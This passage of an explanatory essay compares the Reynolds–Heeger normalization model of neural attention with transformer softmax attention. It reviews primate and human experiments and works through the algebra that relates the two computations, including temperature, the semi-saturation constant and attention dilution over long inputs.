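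Pure response gain would raise the response by the same percentage at every contrast, which the right-hand side of the table does not show. With $g$ = 2 and $\beta$ below 1, the increase at very high contrast cannot exceed a third. Pure response gain requires an attention field so narrow that the attended neurons make up a negligible part of the pool. The denominator then barely changes, and attention doubles the response at every contrast. Most real experiments should fall between these extremes.

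### Three experiments and one equation

Reynolds, Pasternak and Desimone (2000) recorded from V4 while monkeys attended either to a striped pattern in the neuron's receptive field or to one on the other side of the screen. Across 39 neurons that attention affected, it increased firing substantially at intermediate contrasts and modestly at high ones, as contrast gain would imply. Williford and Maunsell (2006) ran a similar experiment in the same area. Attention raised firing by about 80 percent at low contrast and about 20 percent at high contrast, but it added the most spikes at high contrast. This pattern fits neither pure contrast gain nor pure response gain.

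Reynolds and Heeger attributed the difference to stimulus size. The stimuli in the first experiment were small compared with the receptive fields, whereas Williford and Maunsell's filled the receptive field. The monkeys may also have focused their attention more narrowly in the second experiment, because they had to move their eyes accurately to the target instead of releasing a lever when they saw it.

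Reynolds and Heeger did not fit the model to either set of data. They adjusted its parameters, and added small amounts of baseline activity, until the simulated curves looked similar to the data. The stimuli differed little in size between the two simulations (5 and 7 units), while the attention field shrank from 30 units to 7. The difference between the simulated results therefore comes mostly from the assumed width of the monkeys' attention, which neither experiment had measured. The simulations show that one model can produce both results, but whether the monkeys' attention differed in this way remained unknown.

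The third experiment, by Martinez-Trujillo and Treue (2002), placed two motions in the receptive fields of neurons in the motion area MT. They varied the contrast of the preferred motion and kept the contrast of the opposite motion fixed. The monkey attended either to the opposite motion in the receptive field or to the same direction of motion on the other side of the screen. Attending to the motion inside the receptive field mainly changed contrast gain, this time by making the neurons less sensitive.

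The equation explains this result without any assumption about a wide field. The opposite motion doesn't excite the neuron, and its contrast is fixed at $c_N$, so attending to it only adds a constant amount to the denominator:

$$r(c) = \frac{\alpha c}{c + g c_N + \sigma}$$

With $c_N$ and $\sigma$ both at 20 percent, the preferred motion needs 40 percent contrast to reach half the maximum response. Doubling the drive from the opposite motion increases this to 60 percent but doesn't change the maximum.

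The result of this experiment should reverse if both motions always have the same contrast $c$. The response is then $\alpha g c/(g c + c + \sigma)$ with attention on the preferred motion and $\alpha c/(c + g c + \sigma)$ with attention on the opposite one. The denominators are identical, so the first response is $g$ times the second at every contrast. Reynolds and Heeger predicted this change in response gain, and a team with its own model published such an experiment a month later.

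### Tests on single neurons

Lee and Maunsell (2009), in *A Normalization Model of Attentional Modulation of Single Unit Responses*, analysed 25 MT neurons from one monkey. In one task, the monkey attended to either the preferred or the opposite motion, which had matching contrasts. The effect of attention was reasonably close to a change in response gain, as Reynolds and Heeger had predicted. In another task, the monkey attended far outside the receptive field while one motion had twice the contrast of the other. This measured how the stimuli interacted when attention favoured neither.

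Their model treats a neuron's response to a pair of stimuli as a weighted average of its responses to each stimulus alone. The weights depend on contrast, and attention changes only the weights. The model used four parameters to fit 30 measurements from each neuron, covering both tasks. For the median neuron, it explained 95 percent of the variance in the mean responses.

A model without normalization might fit the data as well, but a second result is more direct evidence for normalization. Neurons whose responses depended strongly on the relative contrast of the two stimuli also showed strong effects of attention, and the line relating the two measures passed almost exactly through zero. A neuron without normalization would therefore show almost no effect of attention, as expected if attention works through normalization. The relation also held after Lee and Maunsell accounted for how sharply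 each neuron distinguished the two directions.

This suggested an answer to the old question of why attention strongly affects some neurons and hardly affects their neighbours. In *Tuned Normalization Explains the Size of Attention Modulations*, Ni, Ray and Maunsell (2012) found that differences in normalization explained much of this variation in MT. In tuned normalization, some stimuli contribute more than others to the denominator. Tuned normalization also explained why attending to the preferred stimulus of a pair changes a neuron's firing more than attending to the other does.

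A simplified equation shows how the same attentional signal can have such different effects. Let $L_1$ and $L_2$ be the drives from two stimuli, $g_1$ and $g_2$ their attentional gains, and $w$ the weight of the second stimulus in the pool:

$$R = \frac{g_1 L_1 + g_2 L_2}{g_1 + w g_2 + \sigma}$$

Suppose $L_1$ is 60, $L_2$ is 0 and $\sigma$ is 0.2, and attention doubles the gain of the attended stimulus. If $w$ is 1, the neuron fires at 37.5 spikes per second with attention on the first stimulus and 18.8 with attention on the second, a twofold difference. If $w$ is 0.1, it fires at 52 and 43. The attention signal is the same in both cases, but when $w$ is 0.1 there is little suppression for attention to strengthen or overcome.

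Verhoef and Maunsell's *Attention operates uniformly throughout the classical receptive field and the surround* used this equation in the largest of these tests, with 728 V4 neurons from two monkeys. The monkeys watched for a faint spot on one of several striped patches. Sometimes two patches lay inside a neuron's receptive field. At other times one lay inside and the other in the surround, where it evoked no response by itself but could still suppress the neuron.

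Shifting attention between the two patches had a large effect only if the neuron responded very differently to each patch alone and the weaker patch also suppressed the response to the stronger one. For example, one neuron responded strongly to the patch in its receptive field and not to the one in its surround, but the surround patch suppressed it very little, and attention hardly affected it. The same rule held inside the receptive field and in the surround.

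The model explained 87 percent of the variance in the median neuron, on data that Verhoef and Maunsell had held back from fitting. This fell to 86 percent when they gave every neuron the same attentional gain, and to 77 percent when they let the gain vary but gave every location the same suppressive weight. Most of the variation between neurons therefore seems to come from differences in normalization, with attention supplying a fairly uniform signal. However, all the patches had full contrast, so the experiment did not test how attention changes the response to contrast.

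Cherian (2026), in *Divisive Normalization in Monkey Middle Temporal Cortex*, studied what determines the weights and found that a stimulus normalizes a neuron more strongly when it falls on a more sensitive part of the receptive field. Cherian proposes that the neuron averages all its inputs, weighted by their intensity, including inputs that the experimenter doesn't control, such as spontaneous activity. On this view, normalization always occurs, even when only one stimulus is on the screen.

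### A poor fit in V1

The studies above show that models with normalization fit well, but a model in which attention acts outside normalization might fit as well or better. *Attention and normalization circuits in macaque V1* (Sanayei, Herrero and colleagues, 2015) compared the two kinds of model on 105 V1 neurons from two monkeys. A bar appeared in each neuron's receptive field, either alone or surrounded by 20 other bars, while the monkey attended to it or to a bar on the other side of the screen.

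In some of Sanayei and colleagues' models, attention acted on both the numerator and the denominator, as it does in Reynolds and Heeger's. In others, it changed only the numerator, leaving suppression unchanged. Attention could either multiply the drive or add a fixed amount to it. Sanayei and colleagues chose the best model for each neuron using a criterion that rewards a close fit and penalizes extra parameters.

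Models in which attention bypassed normalization were best for 69 of the 105 neurons. For 59 of these, attention added to the drive instead of multiplying it, which also departs from the Reynolds–Heeger model. Models with one fixed attentional gain for all neurons, which had worked well in MT and later did in V4, were best for only 5 neurons. The strength of surround suppression was positively correlated with the strength of attention's effects in some comparisons and unrelated to it in others.

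Sanayei and colleagues also cite Ghose and Maunsell (2008), who concluded from a V4 study that attention acts through normalization in fewer than 40 percent of neurons. The misfit may therefore extend beyond V1.

V1 receptive fields are so small that the monkeys could not shift attention between competing stimuli inside one, so the experiment did not test the condition where normalization models predict the largest effects. It also used a single contrast, so it could not distinguish contrast gain from response gain. But these limits don't explain why a rival model fitted most of the neurons better. The safest reading is that attention works through normalization when stimuli compete within a receptive field, and that it can also change responses through another mechanism, at least in V1.

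Attention to features raises another difficulty. *Attention to visual motion suppresses neuronal and behavioral sensitivity in nearby feature space* reports that attending to one direction of motion suppresses responses to similar directions. According to the study, a normalization model can produce this only if the attentional feedback, or the inhibition it triggers, covers a wider range of directions than the neuron's excitatory input. The original model already has a broad suppressive field, but the result requires this more specific arrangement.

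### Tests in the human brain

In fMRI scans, attention usually raises the signal by about the same amount at every contrast, rather than changing contrast gain or response gain. Hara, Pestilli and Gardner (2014), in *Differing effects of attention in single-units and populations are well predicted*, asked whether the model could explain this additive shift. They scanned five people who compared the contrasts of striped patches, and estimated that the attention field was 1.4 times as wide as the region the stimulus drove.

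They then simulated a population with that ratio. Neurons that matched the stimulus well in position and orientation showed response gain, and poorly matched ones showed contrast gain. Averaged over the population, the effects came close to the additive shift seen in fMRI, which removes an apparent conflict between fMRI and single-neuron recordings. But the shift appeared across a very wide range of attention-field sizes, so we can infer little about the size of the field from it. Averaging also can't reconcile the model with the additive effects that Sanayei and colleagues found in V1, because those occurred in individual neurons.

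*Normalization governs attentional modulation within human visual cortex* reports an fMRI counterpart to the correlations found in single neurons. Striped patterns evoked weaker responses when they were parallel to their surroundings than when they were perpendicular, and the study used the size of this difference to measure tuned normalization. Small regions of cortex with stronger normalization also showed larger effects of attention.

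Doostani, Hossein-Zadeh and colleagues (2023), in *The normalization model predicts responses in the human visual cortex*, tested attention to whole objects. They showed 19 people semi-transparent pictures of bodies and houses, either alone or one on top of the other. Participants attended to the bodies, the houses or a coloured dot at the centre. Because the overlaid objects occupied the same place, participants could not select one by its location.

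Doostani and colleagues compared three models in V1 and in four higher areas that respond to objects, bodies or scenes. For a preferred object $P$ and a less preferred one $N$, with attention on $P$, the models are:

| Model | Response to the pair |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum | $\beta R_P + R_N$ |
| Weighted average | $(\beta R_P + R_N)/2$ |
| Normalization | $(\beta L_P + L_N)/(\beta + 1 + \sigma)$ |

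Here $\beta$ is the attentional gain, $R_P$ and $R_N$ are the measured responses to each object alone, and $L_P$ and $L_N$ are the drives. Doostani and colleagues fitted each model to half of the data and tested it on the other half. The normalization model predicted the responses best in all five areas. When participants ignored both objects, the weighted average did nearly as well in several areas, which may be why earlier studies found averaging sufficient. The models differed more when participants attended to an object.

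The weighted average in this comparison is a rather weak alternative, because attention raises its numerator while its denominator stays at 2. Doostani and colleagues therefore tried versions that let the two objects have different weights and different attentional gains. Normalization still fitted better, although in the body-selective area its advantage over the most flexible of these versions was not quite statistically significant. A version with saturation also fitted worse than normalization in every area.

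Shifting attention between the objects revealed an asymmetry. When participants attended to the preferred object, the response was almost the same as if the other object were absent, an outcome called winner-take-all. When they attended to the less preferred object, the preferred one still had a clear influence, and the response was closer to an average. Doostani and colleagues measured the asymmetry by how much more the ignored object changed the response in the second case than in the first. Putting their normalization equation into this measure gives

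$$\text{asymmetry} = \frac{\sigma(L_P + L_N)}{(\beta + \sigma)(\beta + 1 + \sigma)}$$

In this version of the model, the asymmetry arises only because the semi-saturation constant $\sigma$ is nonzero. Tuned normalization, as in the MT recordings, could also produce it.

Winner-take-all responses can also occur without attention. Doostani and colleagues cite recordings from category-selective areas of the monkey brain in which the response to a pair often matched the response to the preferred object alone. Normalization can produce this if the other object barely excites the pool. In the earlier equation, adding the second stimulus lowers the response from 50 to 46 when $w$ is 0.1, but to 27 when $w$ is 1. The same division can therefore produce averaging in one area and nearly winner-take-all responses in another.

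The model also had clear failures. In V1, moving attention from the preferred object to the other one did not reliably change the response, and both simpler models predicted this result more closely than the normalization model did. In the scene-selective area, the weighted sum predicted the asymmetry better. Doostani and colleagues kept the contrast constant, so they didn't test the part of the model that separates contrast gain from response gain. The fMRI signal may also saturate, which could exaggerate the asymmetry, although recordings from single neurons show a similar one.

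### Why attention should be selective

In all these models, the attention field is an input, so the equations don't explain why an animal should enhance one stimulus instead of all of them. *Spatiotemporal normalization incentivizes selective attention across space and time* (Chapman and Denison, 2026) shows that normalization may be reason enough, without the usual explanation that attention is a limited resource.

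In one simulation, an observer judged the orientation of two stimuli, with a cue that was right 75 percent of the time about which one would matter. Both stimuli could receive unlimited attentional gain, but performance was best when the gain went selectively to the cued stimulus, because enhancing the other would have increased suppression of the cued one. The advantage disappeared when the stimuli were too far apart, in space or time, to suppress each other. When they were very close together, the best strategy was to aim attention slightly to the side of the cued stimulus away from its neighbour, so that the neighbour received less of it.

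## How closely do the equations match?

The Reynolds–Heeger model turns into softmax exactly if one rewrites two of its terms and switches off three of its features. The model gives neuron $i$ the response

$$R_i \propto \max\left(0,\; \frac{A_i D_i}{S_i + \sigma} - T\right), \qquad S_i = \sum_j s_{ij} A_j D_j$$

with the drive $D$, attention field $A$, constant $\sigma$, threshold $T$ and pool weights $s_{ij}$ as before.

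### From normalization to softmax

Drives and gains are positive, while logits can have either sign. We can therefore write each drive as the exponential of a logit, $D_i = e^{z_i}$, and each gain as the exponential of a bias, $A_i = e^{b_i}$. This doesn't change the model, because every positive number is the exponential of some real number. The attended drive becomes $A_i D_i = e^{z_i + b_i}$.

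Next, set $\sigma$ and $T$ to zero and let all $N$ neurons count equally in a single pool. Because Reynolds and Heeger average over the pool, each weight $s_{ij}$ is $1/N$, and the response is

$$R_i \propto \frac{e^{z_i + b_i}}{\frac{1}{N}\sum_j e^{z_j + b_j}} = N \cdot \text{softmax}(z + b)_i$$

Softmax divides by a sum over items, whereas the neural model divides by an average, so the two differ by a factor of $N$, the number of items. When $N$ is fixed, this factor only rescales the responses. It matters when $N$ varies, as in a transformer, where the pool grows with each token processed. Ten equal items get a softmax weight of 0.1 each and a hundred get 0.01 each, but dividing by the average gives each item a response of 1 in both cases.

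Multiplying a drive by a gain is therefore the same as adding the natural logarithm of the gain to a logit. The peak gains of 2 and 5 in Reynolds and Heeger's simulations would add 0.69 and 1.61. A gain of 1 adds nothing, and a gain of 0 adds minus infinity, which is how a transformer masks later words. *Softplus Attention with Re-weighting Boosts Length Extrapolation in Large Language Models* (Gao, Spratling and Gionfrida, 2026) writes the mask as a table of ones and zeros, multiplied in after the exponential.

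In the earlier example, "the cat slept", the query at "slept" had logits of 0, 2 and 1 and weights of 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24. A gain of 2 on "slept" raises its logit from 1 to 1.69, and the weights become 0.07, 0.53 and 0.39. The ratio of the weight on "slept" to the weight on "cat" doubles, from 0.37 to 0.74. The gain on "slept" also lowers the weight on "cat", just as attention to one stimulus lowers the response to another in the neural model.

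A standard transformer has no separate attention field, but one possible source of the bias $b$ is a change in the query. If the query changes from $q$ to $q + \delta$, each logit changes by $\delta \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k}$, which is larger for keys that match $\delta$ better. For example, if the third entry of the query at "slept" rises from 0 to 1, the logits rise by 0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, because the third entries of the three keys are 1, 1 and 3. The weights become 0.06, 0.47 and 0.47. The change $\delta$ resembles Desimone and Duncan's attentional template, which favours whatever matches it.

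The exact match is less impressive than it looks, because any list of positive numbers that add up to 1, such as parties' shares of a vote, is the softmax of its own logarithms. A more informative similarity is that attention acts before the division in both computations, so boosting one item reduces the others. Boynton's model wouldn't match, because it applies attention after normalization, where boosting one neuron leaves the others unchanged.

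### Exponents and temperature

Models in the neural literature usually raise drives to a power instead of exponentiating them. Reynolds and Heeger used an exponent of 1 in their simulations but noted that fitting real recordings would require a higher exponent, which a suitable firing threshold can approximate. *A Hierarchical Energy-Based Model for Multimodal Cognition* (Varma, 2026) gives the range found in experiments as roughly 2 to 4.

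With exponent $n$ and no constant, the share of a stimulus with contrast $c_j$ is

$$\frac{c_j^n}{\sum_k c_k^n} = \frac{e^{n \log c_j}}{\sum_k e^{n \log c_k}} = \text{softmax}(n \log c)_j$$

So the logit is the logarithm of contrast, multiplied by $n$. In machine learning, a number that divides the logits before softmax is called a temperature, and a lower temperature gives more weight to the highest score. The square root of $d_k$ in a transformer is a temperature. The exponent $n$ is an inverse temperature, because it multiplies the log contrast instead of dividing it.

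Suppose two stimuli have contrasts of 0.5 and 0.25, and $n$ is 2. Their squares are 0.25 and 0.0625, so their shares are 0.8 and 0.2. Softmax gives the same shares, because the logits are 2 ln 0.5 = −1.39 and 2 ln 0.25 = −2.77, and a difference of 1.39 means a ratio of 4 to 1. An exponent of 1 would give shares of 0.67 and 0.33, and an exponent of 4 would give 0.94 and 0.06. As $n$ grows, the stronger stimulus's share approaches 1, unless the two contrasts are equal, in which case each share is 0.5 for any $n$.

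Attention can cancel the stronger stimulus's advantage. A gain of 4 on the weaker stimulus raises its squared contrast from 0.0625 to 0.25, so each stimulus gets a weight of 0.5. The gain adds ln 4 ≈ 1.39 to the weaker stimulus's logit, which makes the two logits equal.

The size of the gain needed depends on where attention acts. Here it multiplied the squared contrast. In the circuit model from *Unconditional stability of a recurrent neural circuit implementing divisive normalization* (Rawat, Heeger and Martiniani, 2024), it multiplies the drive before squaring, so a gain of 2 would be enough. In general, a gain $g$ that acts before the exponent $n$ adds $n \log g$ to the logit, so a small attentional signal has a larger effect when the exponent is high.

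Varma considers the power-law and exponential forms similar in quality but "not mathematically identical". That is right if both receive the same numbers. Softmax applied directly to 0.5 and 0.25 gives 0.56 and 0.44, not 0.8 and 0.2. The two forms also respond differently to changes:

| Inputs | Squared, then divided by the sum | Softmax of the inputs themselves |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.25 | 0.80, 0.20 | 0.56, 0.44 |
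| Both doubled: 1.00 and 0.50 | 0.80, 0.20 | 0.62, 0.38 |
| Both raised by 0.25: 0.75 and 0.50 | 0.69, 0.31 | 0.56, 0.44 |

The power law depends on ratios of input strengths, while softmax depends on differences between logits. Logarithms turn ratios into differences, so the two forms agree exactly if the logit is defined as $n \log c$. Varma's objection is therefore about what a logit represents. In a transformer, the logit is a learned dot product, and the architecture doesn't require it to equal the logarithm of any input's strength.

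### What the constant does

Putting $\sigma$ back has a simple interpretation. With a summing pool, the share of item $j$ is

$$a_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sigma + \sum_k e^{z_k}} = \frac{e^{z_j}}{e^{\log \sigma} + \sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

The right-hand side is an ordinary softmax with one extra item, whose logit is fixed at $\log \sigma$ regardless of the query or the stimuli. In transformer terms, this item's value vector is all zeros, so any weight it takes from the other items contributes nothing to the output.

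The next table uses the contrasts from before, at three overall strengths. The exponent is 2 and $\sigma$ is 0.25. (When the drives have an exponent, so does the constant, and the extra competitor's logit is $n \log \sigma$.)

| Contrasts | Shares without the constant | Shares with the constant | Share of the extra competitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.25 | 0.80, 0.20 | 0.67, 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 0.10 and 0.05 | 0.80, 0.20 | 0.13, 0.03 | 0.83 |
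| 0.02 and 0.01 | 0.80, 0.20 | 0.006, 0.002 | 0.99 |

The ratio between the two stimuli is 4 to 1 throughout. The response depends on the stimuli's overall strength only because of the constant. Without it, a barely visible pair gets the same shares as a vivid one.

Multiplying every drive by the same factor doesn't change the output of softmax, because it adds the same number to every logit and softmax cancels it. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026), a theoretical study of how attention heads learn to copy, uses this cancellation to reduce a two-dimensional description of the scores to one dimension after softmax, since the part that is uniform across a row has no effect.

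The cancellation also removes the contrast-gain effect, one of the two effects of attention that the Reynolds–Heeger model was built to explain. For a small stimulus and a wide attention field, the response was $\alpha g c/(gc + \sigma)$. If $\sigma$ is zero, this is $\alpha$ at any contrast, with or without attention. Softmax keeps the other effect, response gain. For a large stimulus and a narrow field, the response becomes $\alpha g/(g + \beta)$. With the earlier values of $\alpha$ = 60 and $\beta$ = 0.9, a gain of 2 raises it from 32 to 41 spikes per second at every contrast.

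How much the items compete depends on the size of the constant $\sigma$. *A normalization model of visual search predicts single trial human fixations* (2014), which models where people look when they search an image for an object, describes $\sigma$ as setting the strength of normalization. When $\sigma$ is much larger than the activity in the denominator, each item's share is roughly its own drive divided by a constant, and the other items have little effect. They have more effect when $\sigma$ is small, because the activity then makes up most of the denominator.

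The constant also changes how attention works. In the bottom row of the table, a gain of 4 on the weaker stimulus raises its share from 0.0016 to 0.0063 and leaves the stronger one at about 0.006. Almost all of the increase comes from the share held by the constant, the empty competitor. Without the constant, the same gain raises the weaker stimulus from 0.2 to 0.5 and lowers the stronger one from 0.8 to 0.5. Softmax is this limiting case, where any increase in one share comes entirely from the others.

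Reynolds and Heeger average over the pool instead of summing, which gives the constant $\sigma$ more weight. Multiplying the top and bottom of the fraction by $N$ turns $\sigma$ into $N\sigma$, so the extra competitor's logit is $\log \sigma + \log N$. This is equivalent to adding one empty competitor with logit $\log \sigma$ for each item in the pool.

In Rawat and colleagues' circuit, the constant even has its own gain. When the simulated neurons settle, and if every drive is positive, the firing rate of neuron $i$ is

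$$y_i = \frac{(g_i D_i)^2}{(g_0 \sigma)^2 + \sum_j w_{ij} (g_j D_j)^2}$$

where $g_i$ is the gain on the neuron's input, $g_0$ the gain on the constant, and $w_{ij}$ the weights of the pool. If all these gains are equal they cancel, just as a number added to every logit does, with the empty competitor's logit included. Raising $g_0$ alone weakens every response. A circuit could use it to ignore everything at once, which no bias on the items of an ordinary softmax can do.

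### From weights to an output

So far, the shares themselves have been the responses. A transformer goes a step further and uses the weights to average the values. The 1999 circuit model of biased competition does the same if its decay term $A$ is zero. (This $A$ is a rate of decay, not the attention field.)

Let $e_j$ and $i_j$ be the excitation and inhibition that stimulus $j$ sends to the recorded neuron, and let $t_j = e_j + i_j$ be its total input. The neuron's response is $BE/(E + I)$, where $B$ is its maximum rate. Stimulus $j$ alone therefore evokes $y_j = B e_j / t_j$, which means that $B e_j = t_j y_j$. For the pair,

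$$y = \frac{B(e_1 + e_2)}{t_1 + t_2} = \frac{t_1 y_1 + t_2 y_2}{t_1 + t_2} = a_1 y_1 + a_2 y_2, \qquad a_j = \frac{t_j}{t_1 + t_2}$$

This has the same form as the output of softmax attention. The values are the responses to each stimulus alone, and the weights are the softmax of $\log t_j$. Attending to a stimulus multiplies its $e_j$ and $i_j$ by the same factor, which changes $t_j$ but cancels out of $y_j$, so it changes the stimulus's weight but not its value. Adding a bias to a logit in a transformer has the same effect.

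The earlier neuron fires at 60 spikes per second to one stimulus, 10 to another and 35 to the pair, so the two weights are equal. If attention multiplies the first weight by 4, the weights become 0.8 and 0.2 after normalization, and the response is 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 10, or 50. If it multiplies the second weight instead, the response is 20. Each change is equivalent to adding 1.39, the natural log of 4, to the attended stimulus's logit in a softmax.

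With the decay term restored, $A$ adds to the denominator but not the numerator, like $\sigma$. If $A$ is zero, a lone stimulus has a weight of 1 whatever its gain, so attention cannot change the response to it. With $A$ at 0.2 and a gain of 5, Reynolds and colleagues calculated that attention would raise the response to a lone stimulus by 17.5 percent on average.

The decay term also keeps the response to the pair from being an exact average of the measured single responses, because those already include some decay. In the earlier example, where both totals were 1, each single response has a weight of 1.2/2.2, or 0.545. The weights add up to 1.09, so the response to the pair is slightly higher than their average. The 1999 simulations also had an upward offset, of 0.07 on a scale where 1 is the highest response. The recordings had an offset of 0.08 in V4 and almost none in V2.

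A cell's response is one number, whereas a transformer's value is a vector, and an attention head applies a single weight to all its entries. The responses of many cells to the same stimulus also form a vector, and the population's response to a pair of stimuli would be exactly an attention output if the weight on each stimulus were the same for every cell. In the 1999 model, the weights differ because each cell has its own connection strengths. They also vary among real cells, and the weight on the probe ranged from 0.11 to 0.82 in the V4 examples that Reynolds and colleagues plotted.

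A single pool shared by all neurons would solve this problem. If the drives from two stimuli add, the Reynolds–Heeger model with equal pooling and $\sigma = 0$ gives every neuron the same two weights, which are each stimulus's share of the total drive in the pool. But because the attention field is defined over neurons rather than stimuli, it can change a neuron's response to each stimulus alone, relative to other neurons, as well as the weights. Neither neural model therefore fully matches an attention head. The 1999 circuit keeps the values fixed but lets the weights differ between cells. The 2009 model can use the same weights for all cells, but it lets attention change the values.

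### Checking the published claims

Yang and Wang base their claim that the two kinds of attention are "very closely related" on a different correspondence from the one derived above. In their neural equation, a neuron's response is its activity before attention multiplied by an attentional weight, which they match to the softmax weight of a transformer. They present divisive normalization in a separate equation and do not combine the two. So softmax corresponds to the attention field in their account, but to the normalized response in the substitution above.

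The two accounts are compatible. If $r_i$ is the normalized response without attention and $\sigma$ is zero, then

$$\text{softmax}(z + b)_i = \frac{e^{b_i} r_i}{\sum_k e^{b_k} r_k}$$

Yang and Wang multiply each response by its gain, which gives the correct ratios between neurons, but they leave out a second division to restore the total. Without that division, softmax gains can only reduce activity, because none can exceed 1, whereas attention often raises a neuron's firing.

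Yang and Wang also write that normalizing the scores "effectively forces the network to focus on a few key vectors". This is too strong. Normalization makes the weights add up to 1, but four equal logits still give four weights of 0.25. How concentrated the weights are depends on the differences between the logits and on the temperature.

Rawat and colleagues write that changing the input gain in their circuit, together with normalization, is analogous to what an attention head does, with normalization in place of softmax. This is correct for the weights, because if every $w_{ij}$ is 1, their equation is a softmax with logits of $2 \log D_i + 2 \log g_i$ and one extra logit, $2 \log (g_0 \sigma)$, that belongs to no neuron. But in the version they trained on sequences, learned connections from the input and from the circuit's own activity set the gains, without comparing a query with keys.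 Each neuron also keeps its own response, whereas an attention head would add up values.

Varma asks how a brain could compute the softmax that the paper's model uses to choose between letters or speech sounds, and quotes Heeger's 2017 statement that "max pooling (also called softmax) can be approximated by normalization". Max pooling returns the largest of several inputs. Weighting the contrasts of 0.5 and 0.25 by their normalized shares gives 0.45 when $n$ is 2 and 0.485 when $n$ is 4, so the result is close to the maximum of 0.5 and gets closer as the exponent increases. But Heeger's "softmax" is a single number close to the maximum, whereas the softmax function returns a list of weights. Varma's conclusion that a brain could use normalization to make such a choice still holds, because the normalized shares are themselves softmax weights.

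The most direct statement comes from Gao and colleagues, who propose a replacement for softmax in language models. They compare softmax itself with a general form of Heeger's equation,

$$\text{response}_i = \frac{f(x_i)}{\sigma + \sum_k f(x_k)}$$

in which a function $f$, which can take many forms, converts each neuron's input $x_i$ into a drive. Softmax attention, they write, is "essentially a special case of neural competition", with the exponential as $f$. This is correct if $\sigma$ is zero, a condition that their statement leaves out. Their comparison is also with normalization in general, not with the 2009 model, since the equation has no attention field. And it covers only the weights, not the averaging of values.

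Their replacement for softmax comes closer to the Reynolds–Heeger model than they point out. After computing a set of weights that add up to 1, it multiplies each weight by the number of tokens, subtracts 1, and sets any negative result to zero. (The first three positions in a text skip the subtraction.) It then raises the results to a power and divides each by their sum. Multiplying by the number of tokens has the same effect as dividing by the pool's average instead of its sum, and subtracting 1 with a floor at zero is the firing threshold, with $T$ = 1. For the softmax weights in "the cat slept", multiplying by 3 gives 0.27, 2.00 and 0.73, so a threshold of 1 would set every weight to zero except the one for "cat".

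Gao and colleagues compare this step to a neuron's firing threshold. They also suggest, more cautiously, that it plays a similar role to $\sigma$, because it suppresses weak or uniform input. The algebra supports the comparison with the threshold but not with $\sigma$. The subtraction acts on weights that already add up to 1, so it removes below-average items however strong the input is overall. The last division then rescales the surviving weights so they again add up to 1, whereas with $\sigma$ in the denominator, weak input leaves the total well below 1.

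## Where do the two computations come apart, and does it matter?

A change of variables turned the neural equation into softmax, but the two computations still differ in what the division produces, which items compete, and how the result depends on the scale and number of the inputs. They also differ in where the bias comes from and how long the competition takes.

### Responses and routing weights

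In the neural models, division sets a neuron's firing rate, which is the signal the neuron sends on. In a transformer, division sets only the weight on a separate value vector, so you can't tell from the weight alone how much an item contributes. In "the cat slept", the word "the" had a weight of 0.09. It would contribute nothing at any weight if its value were all zeros, but more than the other two words together if its value were (1000, 0).

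A network can use this separation to ignore distractors. *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (2023) considers inputs in which a few "write" tokens matter and many "ignore" tokens do not. In a long input, the "ignore" tokens can take most of the weight. But the matrix that produces the values can remove their contribution, leaving an output that depends only on the "write" tokens, and layer normalization can then restore the output's size. Diluted weights are harmless here as long as the number of "write" tokens stays bounded.

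Softmax also restricts what a head can produce, because positive weights that add up to 1 can only average the values (Richter and Wattenhofer, 2020, *Normalized Attention Without Probability Cage*). A single average cannot compute "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two binary inputs is 1. If both inputs are 1, every average of them is 1, but the right answer is 0. Transformers get around this limit with several heads and layers. The averaging neurons in V4 have a similar limit.

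### Which items compete

A neuron's normalization pool depends on its wiring. The pool consists mainly of neurons with nearby receptive fields, and these neurons contribute unequally. It changes little from one moment to the next. A transformer's pool contains every position that the mask allows, and each head computes separate weights over those positions for each query.

An item can therefore win one competition and lose another at the same time. In the earlier example, the query (2, 1, 0, 1) gave "cat" a weight of 0.67, but with the same keys, the query (0, 2, 2, 0) would give it 0.09. A low weight for one query doesn't change the key or value of "cat" for the others. A neuron, by contrast, has a single normalized response, which it sends to every cell it connects to.

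The competition in a transformer also covers a wider area. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and turns each patch into a token. In the standard design, every token can draw on the whole image from the first layer, whereas a V1 neuron's receptive field covers only a tiny part of the visual field. Some vision transformers, however, restrict attention to small windows.

### Scale and sharpness

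Adding a constant to every logit doesn't change the softmax output, but multiplying every logit by a number greater than 1 makes the competition sharper. In the example, leaving out the square root had this effect because it doubled the logits. Doubling the length of the query vector also doubles the logits, so a transformer can make the competition sharper for one query than for another. In the Reynolds–Heeger model, the exponent sets the sharpness and is the same for every stimulus and task.

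In *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) showed that sharp attention requires large entries in the query and key matrices, particularly when layer normalization limits the size of their input vectors. They also gave about 4,000 tokens of code to two versions of Gemma, Google's family of open language models, and measured the difference between the highest and lowest logit in each head. It averaged 5.7 in the smaller model and 5.8 in the larger. A difference of 5.7 means the highest attention weight is about 300 times the lowest.

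In the larger model, the difference ranged across heads from 0.09, which gives close to a plain average, to 32.7, which gives the lowest-scoring token practically no weight.

### The number of competitors

A ratio of 300 to 1 sounds decisive, but it isn't when there are thousands of competitors. Suppose one relevant item has a logit 5.7 higher than every other item. Its weight then depends on how many others there are:

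| Items | Weight on the relevant item | Logit gap needed for a weight of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.75 | 4.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.23 | 6.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.03 | 9.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003 | 13.8 |

Veličković and colleagues proved that this dilution is unavoidable if the logits stay within fixed limits. Let all $n$ logits lie between $m$ and $M$. The numerator of any softmax weight is then at most $e^M$, and each of the $n$ terms in the denominator is at least $e^m$, so

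$$a_j \le \frac{e^M}{n\,e^m} = \frac{e^{M-m}}{n}$$

The largest possible weight therefore falls toward zero as $n$ grows. They extended the result to whole transformers whose input tokens come from a finite vocabulary and whose heads can attend to every position. The logits in such a network stay within bounds that don't depend on input length, so every head's weights must eventually spread out as the input grows.

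The bound may guarantee dilution only at extreme lengths. For a head with a logit difference of 32.7, it doesn't fall below 1 until there are more than 100 trillion items. *Why Do Accumulated Transformations Extrapolate?* (2026) proves a similar result for nearby relevant tokens and distant irrelevant ones, which applies when the gap between the two groups' logits doesn't grow with the number of distant tokens. The paper notes that this is not a theorem about all trained transformers. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether dilution causes failures at realistic lengths.

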